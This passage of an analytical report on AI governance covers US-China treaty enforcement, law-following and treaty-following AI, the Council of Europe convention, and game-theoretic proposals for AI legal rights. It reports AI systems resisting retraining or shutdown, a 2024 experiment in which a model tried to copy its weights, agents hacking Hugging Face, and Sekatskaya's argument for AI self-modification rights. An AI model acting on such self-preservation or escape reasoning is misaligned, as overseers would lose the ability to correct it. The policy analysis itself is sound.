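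Enforcement between the United States and China is harder. A surprise inspection needs the agreement of the whole council, so as the draft is worded, either country could veto an inspection of its own site. Each would have to rely on its spies and, as a last resort, on something like the sabotage in MAIM. The treaty would still improve on MAIM in one respect. Both governments would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden, so neither could easily mistake a training run above the limit for ordinary business.

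The treaty also lets countries keep their chips. A country that withdrew might be able to build superintelligence quickly, and its rival would face a sudden shift in power that could make a preventive attack tempting. Scher and colleagues note that destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen the time needed to build superintelligence to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep both because existing AI is useful. The case for destroying at least some of them would be stronger if preventing war were the main aim.

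Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement on superintelligence would need unusually harsh enforcement, because a government that understood the danger would cheat only if it expected others to. This is plausible for two cautious governments, but less so if one has a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

### Where governments and developers stood in late 2026

No government had agreed to any of these designs by late 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported an AI agency like the IAEA in 2023, but the scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025 can only assess evidence. The American and Chinese governments were discussing incidents and military uses, not a limit on development. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that the White House task force under Jay Clayton had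 adopted a charter focused on reporting breaches, hacks and rogue models.

In July, over 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition calling for a way to slow AI development. The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that in September Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might slow down, perhaps together with others, but that some might refuse.

In October, Altman described three ways the AI race could end, according to unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. One was an international inspectorate, which he appeared to favour. Another, the "Demis plan", would combine the leading laboratories in an organisation like CERN, which he associated with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", one developer would use self-improving AI to become so powerful that it could "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips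 that AI runs on. Altman called this outcome terrible. The label is misleading because Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an international halt, which was not among Altman's three options.

According to Inc. Russia, Altman complained that there were hardly any workable proposals for limiting the speed of development, and said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its rivals. His position resembles the version of RAND's game in which restraint and racing are both stable. He might accept a limit that bound everyone, but he has a reason to keep racing until one exists.

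The companies' own project is much more modest. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa con todo el poder* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI around the end of the year, modelled on the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Meta and Nvidia opposed it because they thought it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. The three founders are all American companies. Inc. Russia reports that they had not yet agreed on key questions.

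## Would limits based on law and human rights make AI acceptable to rival groups?

A treaty that capped computing power would not settle what the permitted AI systems may do to people. Catholics, communists and libertarians would give a powerful system very different goals, but none of these groups wants it to kill or imprison its members. Groups with such different goals might still agree on a short list of things AI must not do to anyone.

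### Agreement on what AI must not do

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that all civilian AI systems should respect certain negative rights, meaning rights not to be interfered with. The list would almost certainly include the rights to life, security of the person and property, and the right not to be tortured. It would leave out positive rights, such as a right to health care, because these are mainly the duty of states, governments disagree about them more, and it would make little sense to oblige every AI system to provide pensions.

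The political argument relies on what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. One person may object to murder because God forbids it and another because it causes suffering, but both can support a ban without agreeing on the reason. Criminal law protected life and property long before people spoke of human rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that the Chinese constitution and the African and American human rights treaties all protect some basic rights.

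Bajgar and Horenovsky also argue that authoritarian governments could accept limits on machines that they would not accept on themselves, since no government wants dangerous AI "autonomously violating human rights in their streets". This is plausible for a malfunctioning delivery robot, but less so for a system that refuses a police chief's order to arrest peaceful protesters. Such limits would bind a ruler who planned to automate his police, and local authorities in China have bought facial recognition software in response to unrest. Bajgar and Horenovsky set aside military and security uses, which rival states and persecuted minorities have most reason to fear.

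Governments can also agree on a right while disagreeing about what it covers. Bajgar and Horenovsky would therefore define a violation as whatever a designated court, or a similar body, would judge to be one. Before acting, an AI system would predict the ruling, much as a company's lawyer does. It would drop any plan too likely to violate a right and count smaller risks against a plan. The acceptable risk cannot be zero, because almost any action might harm someone.

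Suppose a system can earn a reward of at most 100 from its task, and its designers accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that it kills someone. The penalty for a death must then be at least 100 ÷ 0.0001, or 1 million, because a smaller penalty could still leave a riskier plan worthwhile. Bajgar and Horenovsky's formula instead divides by the probability that the system respects the right to life, apparently by mistake, since this would make the penalty barely more than 100. For comparison with the 1 in 10,000 limit, they calculate that Americans tolerate about 1.3 deaths a year for every 10,000 road vehicles.

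### Hanson's case for law over values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argues that humans should worry less about whether robots share their values and more about whether robots obey the law. People who have to emigrate look for work, cheap goods, and safety from theft and violence, rather than comparing countries' answers to a values survey. Hanson thinks that if robots settle disputes in court and trade for the things they want, their human neighbours don't need to care much what those things are.

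Once robots became vastly more capable than humans, humans would be like people who retire abroad, with few skills to sell but savings to live on. Hanson expects humans to be safe if robots deal with them under the same law that robots use among themselves. Presumably, a robot that let others seize human property would weaken the rules that protect its own property.

There is some historical reason to doubt that legal limits would protect weaker groups. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but in 1838 the federal government drove most of the Cherokee out anyway, while white Americans' property remained secure. One of Hanson's readers objected that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the powerful from cheating, so the law would have to prevent any one AI system from taking control. Hanson's argument is most convincing for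 a world with many AI systems and no dominant one.

Another reply, in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, is that an AI that wanted people to be happy would do far more for them than one that only traded with them. That is true, but rival groups would first have to agree on what the AI should want for people. Shared law is attractive because it lets them avoid that argument.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

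O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want engineers to design AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it helps the user and they expect to get away with it. Their case is strongest for government, where legal immunity often protects officials from being sued afterwards. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say it is essential to check that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power. Under the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, by contrast, officials judge what is lawful.

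Current models can read statutes and judgments directly, whereas earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore place legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a parallel for this status in Spanish law. The core of criminal and constitutional law matters most, along with basic rules on compensation for harm, and the agents would not have to obey every law perfectly.

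A critic of O'Keefe's earlier essay *Law-Following AI 1* argued that if a law is obviously good, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. That depends on whose preferences the AI follows, since an agent that served only a corrupt minister's preferences would not have that reason to obey.

An AI may also know the law without obeying it, as a reader of *Learning Societal Values from Law* objected. Bajgar and Horenovsky gave GPT-3, an early language model, a plan to show people conspiracy videos so that their clicks became easier to predict, and it classed the plan as a violation of freedom of thought. Newer models know far more law. Agents still broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, even though they had almost certainly learned from their training text that hacking is a crime.

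### A worked case: an unlawful detention

Suppose an American federal agency uses an AI agent to prepare detention orders. An official tells it to have a citizen who organised protests held without charge.

1. The agent looks for the law that binds the agency. The Constitution forbids the government to take away anyone's liberty without due process, and a 1971 statute bars it from detaining citizens unless an act of Congress allows it. The United States has also ratified a treaty against arbitrary detention.
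2. The agent makes the first judgement. In hard cases, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, it could consult lawyers, and courts have the last word. This case is easy, so it refuses.
3. The official produces a memorandum from government lawyers that calls the detention legal. The agent has to weigh this against what courts have ruled. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers gave a very narrow definition of torture in an opinion that the department withdrew two years later. An agent that treated such opinions as final would protect nobody.

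Courts can disagree too. In 2002 President George W. Bush had the military hold José Padilla, an American citizen arrested in Chicago, as an enemy combatant. An appeals court in New York ruled in 2003 that the president had no power to do this. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2004 because Padilla's lawyers had filed it in the wrong district. In 2005 an appeals court in Virginia upheld the detention. The government moved him to civilian custody before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the detention was legal.

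When legal sources conflict, Bajgar and Horenovsky would have an AI system ask humans or refrain from acting. An agent that followed this rule in 2004 would not have prepared a new order like Padilla's. It would have had to ask someone other than the official who wanted the detention, ideally a judge. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the matter open, and might let an agent take some actions it thinks could be illegal. Refraining is not always the cautious choice, because if the agent controlled a prison's locks, doing nothing would keep Padilla inside. Designers would need a rule for that situation, such as following the latest judgment that binds the agency.

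The official could still give the job to a human or to an AI system with weaker limits. Refusal would matter most in a heavily automated government, where the agent would do the work of people like the KGB officers who refused to storm the Russian parliament.

### Treaty-following AI

Obedience to national law would reassure a country's citizens more than its rivals. American law allows intelligence agencies to hack Chinese networks, although Chinese law forbids it, so an AI system that followed only American law could help with the hacking. Treaty-following AI would also obey agreements between states, and would refuse to help its own government break one. For example, model specifications could include a rule against violating other countries' sovereignty. In an earlier series of essays, also called *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe argued that lawless AI agents undermine stabilising agreements.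 One likely reason is that a government could use them to cheat while telling very few people.

Treaties are harder to interpret than national laws because there is often no court with the power to decide what they mean. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defences that would have allowed tests of weapons in space. The Soviet Union and many American senators rejected it. An AI agent built to follow the treaty would have had to choose between the two readings, unless the parties had named an arbitrator whose rulings both countries' systems would follow.

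States can also leave treaties lawfully. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice, and AI agents that followed the treaty could have started work on the missile defences it had banned the next day. Six months' warning would still help a rival, but the rival would need to know that the agents followed the treaty and that nobody had secretly retrained them or built others that did not.

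### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, drafted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention. The treaty places duties on governments but does not require any AI system to refuse an order. Governments must take measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, and must seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including independent courts. They must also provide for transparency, oversight and accountability for harm.

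| Activity | What the convention asks of a government |
|---|---|
| AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | Apply the convention |
| AI used by other private companies | Address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by other suitable measures |
| AI used to protect national security | Nothing under the convention, though the activity must respect international law and democratic institutions |
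| National defence | Nothing |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Almost nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

In the detention case, the convention would cover an ordinary police force, but a government could exempt the same arrest by calling it a matter of national security. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted by SecurityWeek, doubted that anyone could effectively enforce obligations with so many caveats. Other human rights law still applies, so the exemption does not make an unlawful detention lawful, but it removes one more layer of supervision where abuse is most likely.

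Governments can choose how to apply the convention to private companies, and they have chosen differently. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, the European Union will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects that exempting most private activity will limit the convention's effect.

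The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. The United States, Britain and Japan have signed, but China and Russia have not.

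*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, suggests why governments hesitate to ratify the convention. Ratification can require a vote in parliament and new laws. Once the convention is in force, its members will meet to interpret it, and a government may not want their interpretations to limit its choices while its competitors are not bound. Signing already obliges a government not to defeat the convention's purpose, but this is a much lighter duty than carrying it out.

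### Unjust laws and conflicting rights

A company that works in both China and Europe may receive a demand from Chinese intelligence for personal data that European law forbids it to hand over. Its AI system can't obey both the demand and the law. Basing the system's limits on a short list of internationally agreed rights would avoid some of these conflicts. In the rest, the system could refuse and leave the dispute to governments.

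Some laws are unjust even where they are clear. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and an AI agent that obeyed it would have tirelessly helped to catch them. Bajgar and Horenovsky answer that human rights can take precedence over ordinary statutes. But they define those rights by what a court would decide, and in 1857 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on slavery in American territories partly because the ban took away slaveholders' property. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that courts and treaties must be able to correct old mistakes, but until that happens, a large number of AI systems could enforce a mistake more thoroughly than people ever did.

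A government can also change the law to suit itself. In March 1933 the German parliament, with many of its members under arrest or in hiding, gave Hitler's government the power to make laws alone. An AI agent that obeyed any formally valid law would have obeyed his decrees from then on. O'Keefe and colleagues base their argument on laws that a democracy has enacted, so it offers little guidance on what an agent should do once the democracy is gone. Requiring agents to follow the law would still slow down a ruler who did not yet control the legislature, because he would have to change the law in public before his agents would help him.

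Rights can also conflict. Courts usually weigh them case by case, and Bajgar and Horenovsky hope that AI could learn to do the same. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions, but courts and governments differ in how they weigh the others. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, ruling that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers. That same year, Russia adopted a law that permits such an attack. Both countries recognise a right to life, but an air defence system that satisfied one country's law could violate the other's.

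Negative rights would also do little to stop AI from making people destitute. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and all of those purchases could be legal. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that many people starved in Bengal in 1943 because they could not afford food, not because there was too little of it. Hanson's retirees are safe only if they own assets, but most people now live mainly on wages.

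Bajgar and Horenovsky reply that negative rights are a minimum, that engineers can add positive goals to them, and that providing for people remains the state's job. This is a good answer if the state is still willing to provide for its citizens when it no longer needs their work. If it is not, people could lose their livelihoods without anyone violating their negative rights, and they might still revolt. Threshing machines, for example, provoked the Swing riots even though farmers had bought them legally.

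## Would legal rights for AI systems prevent conflict with humans?

The negative rights just described protect people from AI systems. Some lawyers and philosophers would also give rights to the systems themselves, because a system with something to lose might have less reason to fight. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this. Its argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve kindness.

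### What the law allows now

Under current law an AI system is property and has no rights or duties, however capable it is. Its owner may copy, alter or delete it, and the courts and police will support the owner against anyone who interferes. American law recognises contracts that software makes automatically, but these bind the people or companies that use the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

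The legislatures of Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 banned legal personhood for AI. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission never proposed a law to create that status.

Non-humans can have legal rights. Companies, for example, own property, sign contracts and sue in their own names. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could already set up an American limited liability company, put software in charge of it and then withdraw, though other scholars dispute this.

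### Why each side would attack

Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AI systems that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people don't want. The systems must also be able to predict what people will do and plan around it. They must be moderately powerful, with some chance of escaping human control but no certainty of winning a fight with humans.

Suppose such a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, and the owner could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The owner gains by replacing it, but the system cannot achieve its goals once it is gone, so it does better by resisting. The police and perhaps the army would then help the owner, which gives the system a reason to disable them too.

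Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AI systems as a two-player game in which each side can "attack" the other or "ignore" it, meaning leave it alone. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For AI systems, it means permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals. A limited attack would invite a counterattack, so a side that attacks aims for total victory.

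| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI systems leave humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the AI systems attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The AI systems face the same choice, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Threats of punishment don't help, because the AI systems already expect to lose everything.

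The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker takes the resources the loser would have used, that attacking is easier than defending, and that war destroys more when both sides fight.

The most doubtful assumption is that a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If war wrecked the power stations and chip factories that AI systems need, a one-sided attack might be worth only 2,500. Peace would then be stable without any new rights, if each side expected the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also treat humanity as a single player. But a developer would profit from deleting a system while everyone shared the risk of retaliation, and two hostile groups of people could each send obedient AI systems to fight the other,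 which AI rights would do little to prevent.

Some evidence suggests that current systems resist changes to their goals. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus a chance to copy its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, out of the company's control. In one setting it tried 35 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when it had no information about a new training objective. The researchers had made escape easy, so the result is evidence that the model tends to attempt escape, not that it could succeed in practice.

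### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

A law against deleting an AI system or changing its goals without good reason would still let owners make it work for them all day. Salib and Goldstein therefore replace the human option to attack with an option to exploit in their model. With a legal penalty for mistreatment, an obedient system's payoff is 1,500 instead of zero, and the humans' payoff is 3,500 instead of 5,000.

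| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems obey** | AI systems 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

This seems to keep the peace, but only while humans exploit the systems. An exploited system gets more by obeying than by attacking, and humans get more by exploiting an obedient system than by leaving it alone. If people became kinder and left the systems alone, the systems would gain by attacking, because their payoff would be 5,000 instead of 3,000.

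The result also depends on the starting numbers. The law must transfer more than 1,000 to the systems, or they will rebel, and it must leave humans with more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting the systems. A transfer can meet both conditions only if a one-sided attack was originally worth more than 4,000. At 3,999, both sides still have a reason to attack in the original game, but no transfer meets both conditions.

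Even a suitable transfer would be hard to trust, because anything the systems gained would come from humans, who would always be tempted to take it back. If people also expected AI to grow stronger, they would have a reason to attack before it did. The same commitment problem can lead a declining state to attack a rising one.

### How trade could make peace worth more

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Today the buyer could take the vaccine and withhold the computing time, and the system's owner could confiscate anything the system earned.

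A single sale poses the same dilemma on a small scale. Suppose the buyer and seller each get 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they trade honestly, but if one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Each does better by cheating, so they don't trade. If a court can make a cheat pay compensation, either side would get only 2 by cheating, so both keep their word.

A contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other would be worthless, because the winner of a war could destroy the court that enforces it. But courts can enforce small contracts, and the two sides can keep making them. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, both sides gain more from peace after 1,667 trades, which bring each of them 5,001. Further trades add to that gain.

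Salib and Goldstein leave out the fact that people usually value later gains less, and say that including it would only increase the number of trades required. That is true only if trade is frequent enough. If each side valued next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's, as in the earlier example of preventive war, daily trades would be worth about 10,400 in all. Weekly trades would never be worth more than about 1,500, however long they continued. The argument therefore holds only if gains from trade are large or very frequent, and if neither side knows when trade will end, since each would otherwise have a reason to attack just before the last trade.

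Peace is still not the only stable outcome. A system that expects an attack does better by attacking too. How sure it must be that humans will keep the peace depends on how much trade it expects:

| Trades expected | Value of peace | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,300 | 9,900 | 17% |

Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant AI systems legal rights early, while governments could still exploit the systems safely. Giving up the profit from exploiting them would be a credible signal that humans intend to trade.

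The evidence offered for the argument includes studies of trade between people. Indian cities with a long history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between them. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Most studies of states also link trade with peace, although Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. All of this evidence concerns humans, who cannot replace their trading partners with copies of themselves, as AI systems might be able to.

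### When AI systems no longer need people

Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan fails if people have nothing to sell. AI systems could buy land and minerals from humans for a while, but once they had bought what they wanted, peace would depend on the value of human work.

They think this value could last even after humans are no longer better than AI at any task, because of comparative advantage. They imagine an AI that is better than people at everything and whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Repairing a server would take it an hour of chip time, in which it could find primes worth 100 to it. A human mechanic is slower but accepts a payment that costs the AI 20, so the AI hires the mechanic and spends the hour on primes. The better it becomes at finding primes, the more it gains from delegating the repairs.

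Legal rights would prevent conflict only if the AI is short of something that people don't need. People can live without advanced chips, but not without energy. If energy were the scarce resource and an AI needed less of it than a human mechanic to make repairs, the AI would make them itself instead of hiring the mechanic. It would also gain by taking the mechanic's energy.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. They could still have done some jobs, but tractors had made their work worth less than the cost of keeping them. Humans, unlike horses, own property, and could live off it like the retirees in Hanson's comparison if AI systems respected their ownership. But the gains from trade would not explain why AI systems would respect the property of people they no longer needed.

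Salib and Goldstein suggest measures that might postpone conflict. The law could forbid AI systems to improve at jobs that people still do better, and people could learn skills that complement AI. Governments could also prepare to destroy advanced chip production if AI systems attacked, so that the AI systems would gain less from winning. But a false alarm could lead governments to destroy the chip industry needlessly.

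### Wealth and copies

An AI system that could earn money might spend it on weapons, political influence or research to make itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to very weak systems, which people can control, or to overwhelmingly strong ones, which could win a war anyway. They think war with systems in between is practically certain without rights, so granting rights would at worst delay it.

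Delaying war could still be harmful if it made human defeat more likely. Suppose humans would win half of all early wars but only one in ten later wars, after the AI system had grown rich. If rights delayed war and cut its likelihood from 100 per cent to 40, the chance of human defeat would fall from 50 per cent to 36. But if war had been only 50 per cent likely without rights, granting them would raise the chance of defeat from 25 per cent to 36. Whether rights make defeat less likely therefore depends heavily on whether the original game's estimate of the likelihood of war is accurate.

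Salib and Goldstein's main safeguard is to attach duties to the rights. A system could lose its property or its licence to trade if it improved its own abilities without human oversight, bought weapons or hid how it was using its computing power. The penalties would have to reflect how much closer an offence brought the system to being uncontrollable, even if nobody had yet been harmed. These penalties depend on the system having rights, because it can't lose property or a licence it never had. Salib and Goldstein would also refuse AI systems any general right to privacy, to improve themselves or to reproduce. They take no firm position on whether AI systems should be able to vote.

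Copying also raises the question of who holds the rights. Salib and Goldstein do not settle it, but suggest that copies will behave like one decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate. The law could then treat them like the branches of a company, with one bank account and one set of debts. Without such a rule, a system could borrow money, copy itself, and leave one copy with the money and another with the debt. Courts can already recover assets that a failing company moves to escape its creditors, but to do the same with AI systems they would need to know which copies belonged together. That would become difficult once someone retrained a copy to pursue different goals.

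### Would humans keep their promise?

A legislature that grants property rights to AI systems can later repeal those rights. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would lose from a repeal because it would end their trade with AI systems. Foreign companies and immigrants usually cannot vote in the United States, yet the country enforces their contracts and doesn't tax away everything they earn, partly because it benefits from their business.

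Governments do not always protect trade that benefits them. Salib and Goldstein themselves describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. This damaged Portugal's commerce, but the Inquisition kept the property and the king could do little to stop it. An AI developer would be in a somewhat similar position, because it might profit from cancelling the rights of its own systems while the rest of society lost the benefits of peace.

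Salib and Goldstein expect that if people granted AI systems rights too early and regretted it, people would unite to withdraw those rights after a serious attack. This answers a human worry, but it makes the promise of rights harder for AI systems to believe, because they could infer that one rogue system's crime might lead humans to take every other system's property.

They also consider the objection that law is irrelevant because self-interest alone would produce either peace or war. They reply that someone has to change the law first, since a judge would not enforce a contract with an AI system merely because doing so was wise, and a company would not give its old models bank accounts unless it had to.

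### Rights that allow an off-switch

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, among others, fear that rights would stop people from shutting down a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) think that rights are compatible with the ability to shut a system down. They distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and saves its weights and current state so that someone can restart it.

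Governments can already legally restrict people's liberty for a time to protect others, through quarantine, detention before trial and compulsory psychiatric care. Alexander and Simon would treat the suspension of an AI system similarly, with regular safety reviews. American courts generally decide what procedure is due by weighing what a person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's needs, an approach the Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Under that approach, suspension would be easier to justify than deletion, because an official who suspends the wrong system can correct the error. In an emergency, the hearing could take place after the suspension.

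Alexander and Simon have stronger rights in mind than Salib and Goldstein do. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (November 2025), they and Frédéric Pinard asked which legal status for AI systems would fit best with the rest of the law. They thought it adequate to treat current systems as objects, but tentatively favoured recognising some advanced future systems as persons through legal identity, the procedure by which states recognise human beings. A state creates a company by registering it and can dissolve it, so giving an AI system a company's status would create no new obstacle to shutting it down. But a birth certificate records a person who already exists, and cancelling it doesn't end that person's rights.

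Alexander and Simon do not recommend building such systems. They describe a ban as a possible "plan A" and their own proposal as "plan B". They suggest that a system might cooperate with suspension if it expected to survive, so its cooperation would depend on how likely a restart is. Suppose a system that submits receives a payoff of 3,000 from peaceful coexistence if it is restarted and nothing if it stays off, while one that resists receives 1,000. It gains by submitting only if the chance of a restart is above one in three. Officials would also have to guard the stored weights, which a thief could use to run the system elsewhere. The promise of a restart would not remove the gain from a surprise attack, so it would work better alongside trade than alone.

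### A contract instead of control

Sekatskaya would go further. She argues that developers now rely on threatening to modify or destroy any system that does not accept their values. This works only if the system acts to preserve itself and people stay permanently ahead of it. She thinks current models already act to preserve themselves, but that people cannot stay ahead once systems become faster and more intelligent than they are. A system under threat also has a reason to imitate good values until it can escape.

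Her alternative is a synthetic social contract, in which humans and advanced AI systems cooperate because both benefit. She argues that systems able to act on reasons and keep a stable character should have the right to modify themselves and protection from outside interference they have not agreed to. A system would then have much of the control over its weights that its owner has now.

To explain why a free system might stay friendly, she imagines a pill that would stop people caring about babies. Decent people would refuse it even for a reward, because they care about the babies it would lead them to harm. A system that identified with human-friendly values might likewise refuse to delete those values.

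A weakness of her proposal is that a system with bad values would have the same reason to keep them, and engineers who found the fault could not correct it without the system's consent.

| Proposal | What an AI system could claim | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Salib and Goldstein | Property, enforceable contracts and compensation for harm | Fine it, inspect it and forbid it to improve itself |
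| Alexander and Simon | Continued existence, if it qualifies as a natural person | Suspend it, subject to review |
| Sekatskaya | Freedom to change itself and protection from unwanted interference | Deal with it by consent, as with other people |

The proposals conflict on the points that matter most for safety. Salib and Goldstein expect a right to self-improvement to make conflict more likely, because a system could quickly become too strong to have any use for people. Sekatskaya counts interruption by developers among the interventions that destroy a system's freedom, which is hard to reconcile with a compulsory off-switch.

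### Rights for the sake of AI systems

A separate argument for legal rights is that some AI systems may be able to suffer, and mistreating them would then be wrong even if they could never retaliate. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough to give a being moral standing or whether it must also feel pleasure and pain, and scientists disagree about how to detect either in a machine.

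The welfare and safety arguments for AI rights can protect different systems. A weak system that suffered would have a strong welfare claim but almost no safety claim, because it would threaten nobody, while the reverse would be true of a dangerous system that felt nothing. Salib and Goldstein think the safety argument is more likely to persuade people, because people tolerate factory farming even though many of the animals can suffer. They add that rights to own property and make contracts would let an AI system obtain whatever is good for it, even if humans didn't know what that was.

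But a system could own property and still suffer from the restrictions that Salib and Goldstein recommend. They think it might not be wrong to deny AI systems privacy or reproduction, and that withdrawing rights that were granted to keep humans safe has lower moral stakes than withdrawing a person's rights. If the systems could suffer, human safety might still justify these measures, but a government would also have to weigh the harm to the systems.
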